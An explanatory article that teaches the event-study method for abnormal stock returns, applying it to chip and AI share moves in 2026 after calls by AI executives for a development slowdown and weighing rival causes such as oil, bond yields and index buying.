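Economists have used event studies since the 1960s to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share's price. They compare the share's return on the day of the news with the return it would usually have had, given what the rest of the market did. The difference is the abnormal return:

**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

- The **actual return** is the percentage change in the share's price from one day's close to the next.
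- The **market return** is the same change for a broad index, such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large American companies.
- **β** (beta) is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2 percent when the market falls 1 percent.
- **α** (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. For a single day it is usually close to zero.

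Researchers estimate alpha and beta from several months of earlier trading, and stop before the event so that it doesn't distort the estimates.

The method detects only surprises. If investors expect an announcement, they buy or sell before it comes, so the price may hardly change afterward even if the announcement is very important.

### Nvidia on 14 September

Nvidia closed 3.3 percent lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and the S&P 500 fell about 0.5 percent. This example assumes that alpha is zero and beta is 1.8. The beta is illustrative, not estimated from Nvidia's past trading.

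- Expected return: 0 + 1.8 × (−0.5%) = −0.9%
- Abnormal return: −3.3% − (−0.9%) = −2.4%

More exact closing figures give almost the same result. The Korean site iNews24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026) puts Nvidia's fall at 3.36 percent and the index's at 0.48 percent, which makes the abnormal return −2.5 percent. A market decline of that size would ordinarily cause only about a quarter of Nvidia's loss.

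The choice of beta matters little here because the market barely moved. A beta of 1 gives an abnormal return of −2.9 percent, and a beta of 2.5 gives −2.2 percent.

A more awkward problem is that the standard calculation slightly understates how badly Nvidia did compared with other companies, because part of the "market return" in the formula is Nvidia's own fall. Nvidia is the largest company on Wall Street and moves the S&P 500 more than any other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026). If it made up 8 percent of the index, for example, the other companies together would have fallen only 0.23 percent, and Nvidia's abnormal return would be about −2.9 percent.

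A result of −2.5 percent also has to be large compared with Nvidia's usual daily variation. If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, one at least this large, up or down, would occur about once a week. The result on 14 September may therefore not have been very unusual for Nvidia alone.

The 5.9 percent fall in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, is stronger evidence. An index usually varies less than a single share because good news at one company offsets bad news at another. Early that morning, Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) noted that a fall of about 6 percent would be the index's worst since 1 July.

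### The lowest price and the closing price

Some of the largest losses reported for that day were based on prices that lasted only minutes. Mint reported losses during trading, before most of the shares it listed had partly recovered.

| Company | Fall during trading, from Mint | Fall at the close, from iNews24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Broadcom | 5% | 4.8% |
| AMD | 6.5% | 4.4% |
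| Intel | 8% | 5.6% |
| Marvell | 9.5% | 7.3% |

Combining Nvidia's low for the day with the market's closing return gives an abnormal return of −3.4 percent, more than a third larger than the correct one. Mint also reported a day's low of 28,867 points for the broad Nasdaq Composite index, which closed lower, at 26,186. The figure fits the Nasdaq 100, a separate index of large companies, which closed at 29,127.

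Errors in the market return also distort estimates of abnormal returns. STL.News' *Stock Market Today, Monday, September 14, 2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 closed down 0.78 percent and the Nasdaq 1.09 percent, but the actual falls were 0.48 and 0.56 percent. With the incorrect S&P 500 figure, Nvidia's abnormal return shrinks to −2.0 percent.

Whether a slowdown looked bad for Meta depended on the time of the report. Its shares were down more than 1 percent before the market opened, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*, and an early report in The Straits Times also listed Meta among the losers. Reuters reported Meta's shares up around 2 percent by 9:45 a.m., and they were still up about 1.4 percent when Roytburg described the morning's trading.

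### Oil, bonds and the Federal Reserve

Roytburg warned that "everything investors dislike is happening at once". Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel that morning, after a drone attack led Saudi Arabia to close an important pipeline. The yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023. Higher yields make shares less attractive by comparison and borrowing for data centres more expensive. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at about 90 percent.

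Reporters attributed the same closing prices to different causes. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) attributed the market's fall to the AI executives' "unexpected calls". RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) said trading largely followed the price of oil, and treated the slowdown calls as a further cause of selling in technology shares.

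The timing of the price changes helps to decide between these explanations. Brent gave back most of its gain and settled at $105.68, up about 1 percent. By evening the 10-year yield was slightly lower than on the previous trading day. The Nasdaq fell as much as 1.3 percent but closed down only 0.6 percent. The chipmakers' index, however, was down about 6 percent at 9:45 a.m. and still down 5.9 percent at the close. Oil is therefore a plausible explanation for the swings in the market as a whole, but a poor one for the fall in chip shares.

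The expected rate rise is a weak explanation for either. Investors who thought it very likely on Friday had already taken it into account, so only a change in the odds could have moved prices much on Monday.

### Who gained while chipmakers fell

Shares in several of the chipmakers' largest customers rose in morning trading, with Alphabet up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, because their sector, communication services, closed 2.8 percent higher. The technology sector, which includes Nvidia, closed 1.7 percent lower. An index of software companies rose 3.3 percent.

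This split is better evidence that the essay affected share prices than the overall fall is. Expensive oil and higher interest rates would have hurt most of these companies together, and software companies are especially sensitive to interest rates because investors value them for profits many years away. A slowdown would affect these companies in different ways. It could reduce chipmakers' sales and delay new AI competitors to software companies. Analysts argued that day that it could also leave chipmakers' customers with more cash.

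Other explanations are possible. Software shares had been falling for several sessions, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*, and Mint reports that chip shares had just rallied briefly, so some investors may have been reversing recent trades. Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* adds that Microsoft published a draft AI policy that day, promising to keep its systems under human oversight.

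Amazon doesn't fit the pattern. It is one of the biggest builders of data centres, and a fund manager preparing for slower spending had bought its shares in July, but on the morning of 14 September they were down about 1.6 percent. The simple version of the theory, in which suppliers lose and customers gain, also became popular only after people had seen the prices, which makes it less convincing than a prediction made beforehand.

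Even if the weekend's news caused the split, that news included more than the essay's proposal. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay, and Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell more than 10 percent in Tokyo. Its shareholders had good reason to dislike the postponed sale whether or not they expected AI research to slow down.

Any damage the essay did to chip shares was brief. The Nasdaq closed at a record a week later, led by chipmakers, as oil prices and bond yields fell, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). Nvidia reached a record in October. Investors may have decided that no slowdown was coming, or other good news may have outweighed the risk of one.

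### Days without a call for a slowdown

If slowdown calls move Nvidia's share price, its abnormal returns should differ between days with a call and days without one. On 22 October, AI shares fell worldwide because of worries about high prices and the cost of borrowing to build data centres. Nvidia lost 4.4 percent and the S&P 500 lost 1.2 percent. AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026) describes another such fall on 16 July, twelve days before AI company employees published their letter. The S&P 500 fell 0.5 percent that day although most of its shares rose, and Dunya News, which carried the same agency report, adds that Nvidia fell 2.4 percent.

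The table uses the same assumed beta of 1.8 for those days and for the first trading day on which investors could react to each of Amodei's two essays. The closing prices for 30 November come from AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower*.

| Date | Call for a slowdown? | S&P 500 | Nvidia | Expected | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | No | −0.5% | −2.4% | −0.9% | −1.5% |
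| 14 September | Yes, two days earlier | −0.5% | −3.4% | −0.9% | −2.5% |
| 22 October | No | −1.2% | −4.4% | −2.2% | −2.2% |
| 30 November | Yes, that morning | +0.6% | +1.4% | +1.2% | +0.2% |

Nvidia's shares did almost as badly on 22 October, relative to the market, as they did after the first essay. They did not do badly after the second, in which Amodei asked Congress for a legal speed limit and backed an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Perhaps investors already knew his views by then, or a general recovery in AI shares hid the effect. Four days chosen because reporters wrote about them are not enough to settle the question, but they give no sign that a call for a slowdown reliably lowers Nvidia's share price.

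### Three harder cases

The July letter is a poor test because its signatories asked only for the means to pace AI development later. Even an investor who fully agreed with it had little reason to expect lower chip sales soon. The letter also appeared on the first day of a scheduled Federal Reserve meeting, in a week when several large technology companies usually report their results.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra should be more informative because it was an actual delay, but other market news that day would have hidden any harm to share prices. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. The same day, the 10-year yield reached 5.23 percent, its highest since 2007, and the S&P 500 fell 0.8 percent, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026).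 Nvidia rose after announcing a very large purchase of its own shares, which tends to lift a share price. If the Journal's report came out after trading ended at 4 p.m., any effect would have appeared the next day.

**The midterm elections** made a legal limit on AI or data centres more likely. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes heavy losses on 5 November, two days after the Democrats' victory. Investors had already had a full day of trading to react to the result. Some had probably expected it, in which case part of its effect came before the vote. But Head Topics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data* lists possible halts to data centre construction among investors' worries that month, along with debt, high interest rates and doubts about whether AI would ever earn enough.

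News about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, moved the company's share price far more than any of these events. Huang resigned in the second week of November. On 16 November Nvidia led a 1.9 percent fall in the S&P 500, as La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/16/2026* (2026) reports. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, its shares rose 31.5 percent in a day, more than nine times as much as they had fallen after Amodei's first essay.

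### Anthropic on 30 November

Investors had at least nearly six hours to read Amodei's second essay before the market closed. The article by Lotz carries two publication times, 9:07 and 10:04 a.m. in New York, and trading ran from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The difference matters for a study of the first minutes of the reaction, because the opening price would already reflect some of the response to news released at 9:07, while news released at 10:04 could not have affected the first half hour of trading.

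Anthropic's shares had closed at $91.88 on the previous trading day. By 11:30 a.m. they had risen 8.5 percent to $99.73, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026). They closed at $106.45, according to the Associated Press.

Nobody could estimate a reliable beta for Anthropic, because its shares had traded on only six earlier days and had swung wildly. They touched $115 on the first day and fell below the $83 offer price the following week. Still, the market rose so little on 30 November that even a beta of 3 would account for only 2 of the 15.9 points. Most of the rise must have had causes closer to Anthropic, and there were several besides the essay:

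- **A rebound in AI shares.** Technology shares had begun to recover the week before. The chip index was up 3 percent at 11:30 a.m., and Alphabet, which owns part of Anthropic, gained 7.35 percent by the close.
- **Compulsory buying.** Tech Trenches writes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that copy those indexes have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the essay.
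- **Other AI news.** According to The Business Times, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. OpenAI published its own essay hours after Amodei's.

Almost half of the day's gain came after 11:30 a.m. Investors usually react to public news about a large company within minutes, so the essay is a better explanation for the morning's rise than for the afternoon's. Index funds tend to trade near the end of the day, so their buying is a better explanation for the afternoon's rise.

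Tech Trenches may be right to conclude that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", but the share price cannot show it. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, so it was mostly old news on 30 November. An event study can only measure the effect of what was new, such as the 14-day wait and the proposals for Congress.

### The proposal or the coverage?

The price changes calculated so far reflect everything investors learned between one market close and the next, so they cannot separate the effect of Amodei's proposal from the effect of the news coverage. A proposal affects share prices if it changes what investors expect companies and governments to do. Coverage has a further effect if its wording or quantity leads investors to trade even though they have learned nothing new.

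News coverage can move share prices. In September 2008, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced online and looked like current news. Shares in the airline's parent company lost about three quarters of their value within minutes. They recovered most of the loss once people noticed the mistake, but still closed about 11 percent lower.

Amodei published his first essay on a Saturday, and by the time American markets opened on Monday, investors had seen two days of articles, interviews and endorsements. Monday's returns would combine any effect of the essay with any effect of that coverage, so this is a bad case for separating the two.

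The November essay is more promising because it appeared on a trading day. A researcher would need a record of every trade in Anthropic, Nvidia and similar companies with its exact time, and the exact time of Amodei's post and of each headline. The headline times should come from the news agencies' own feeds for traders, since a website may publish the same story later. The researcher could then look for three things:

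1. whether prices moved after Amodei's post but before the first headline;
2. whether they moved again when later headlines repeated what investors already knew;
3. whether they moved differently after Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic had delayed a model's release than after the Associated Press wrote, correctly, that it had delayed training.

If share prices moved before any headline appeared, that would suggest investors were reacting to the proposal, whereas a move after a repeated or inaccurate headline would suggest they were reacting to the coverage. With only one essay, an unrelated event in the same few minutes could explain the move, so the researcher would have to repeat the test for other proposals.

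The answer may also depend on how soon after the post the researcher checks prices. A 4,000-word essay takes about 15 minutes to read, while automated programs can trade on a headline in less than a second. Prices in the first few minutes would mostly reflect traders' responses to the headlines, and only later prices could reflect the judgement of people who had read Amodei's proposal.
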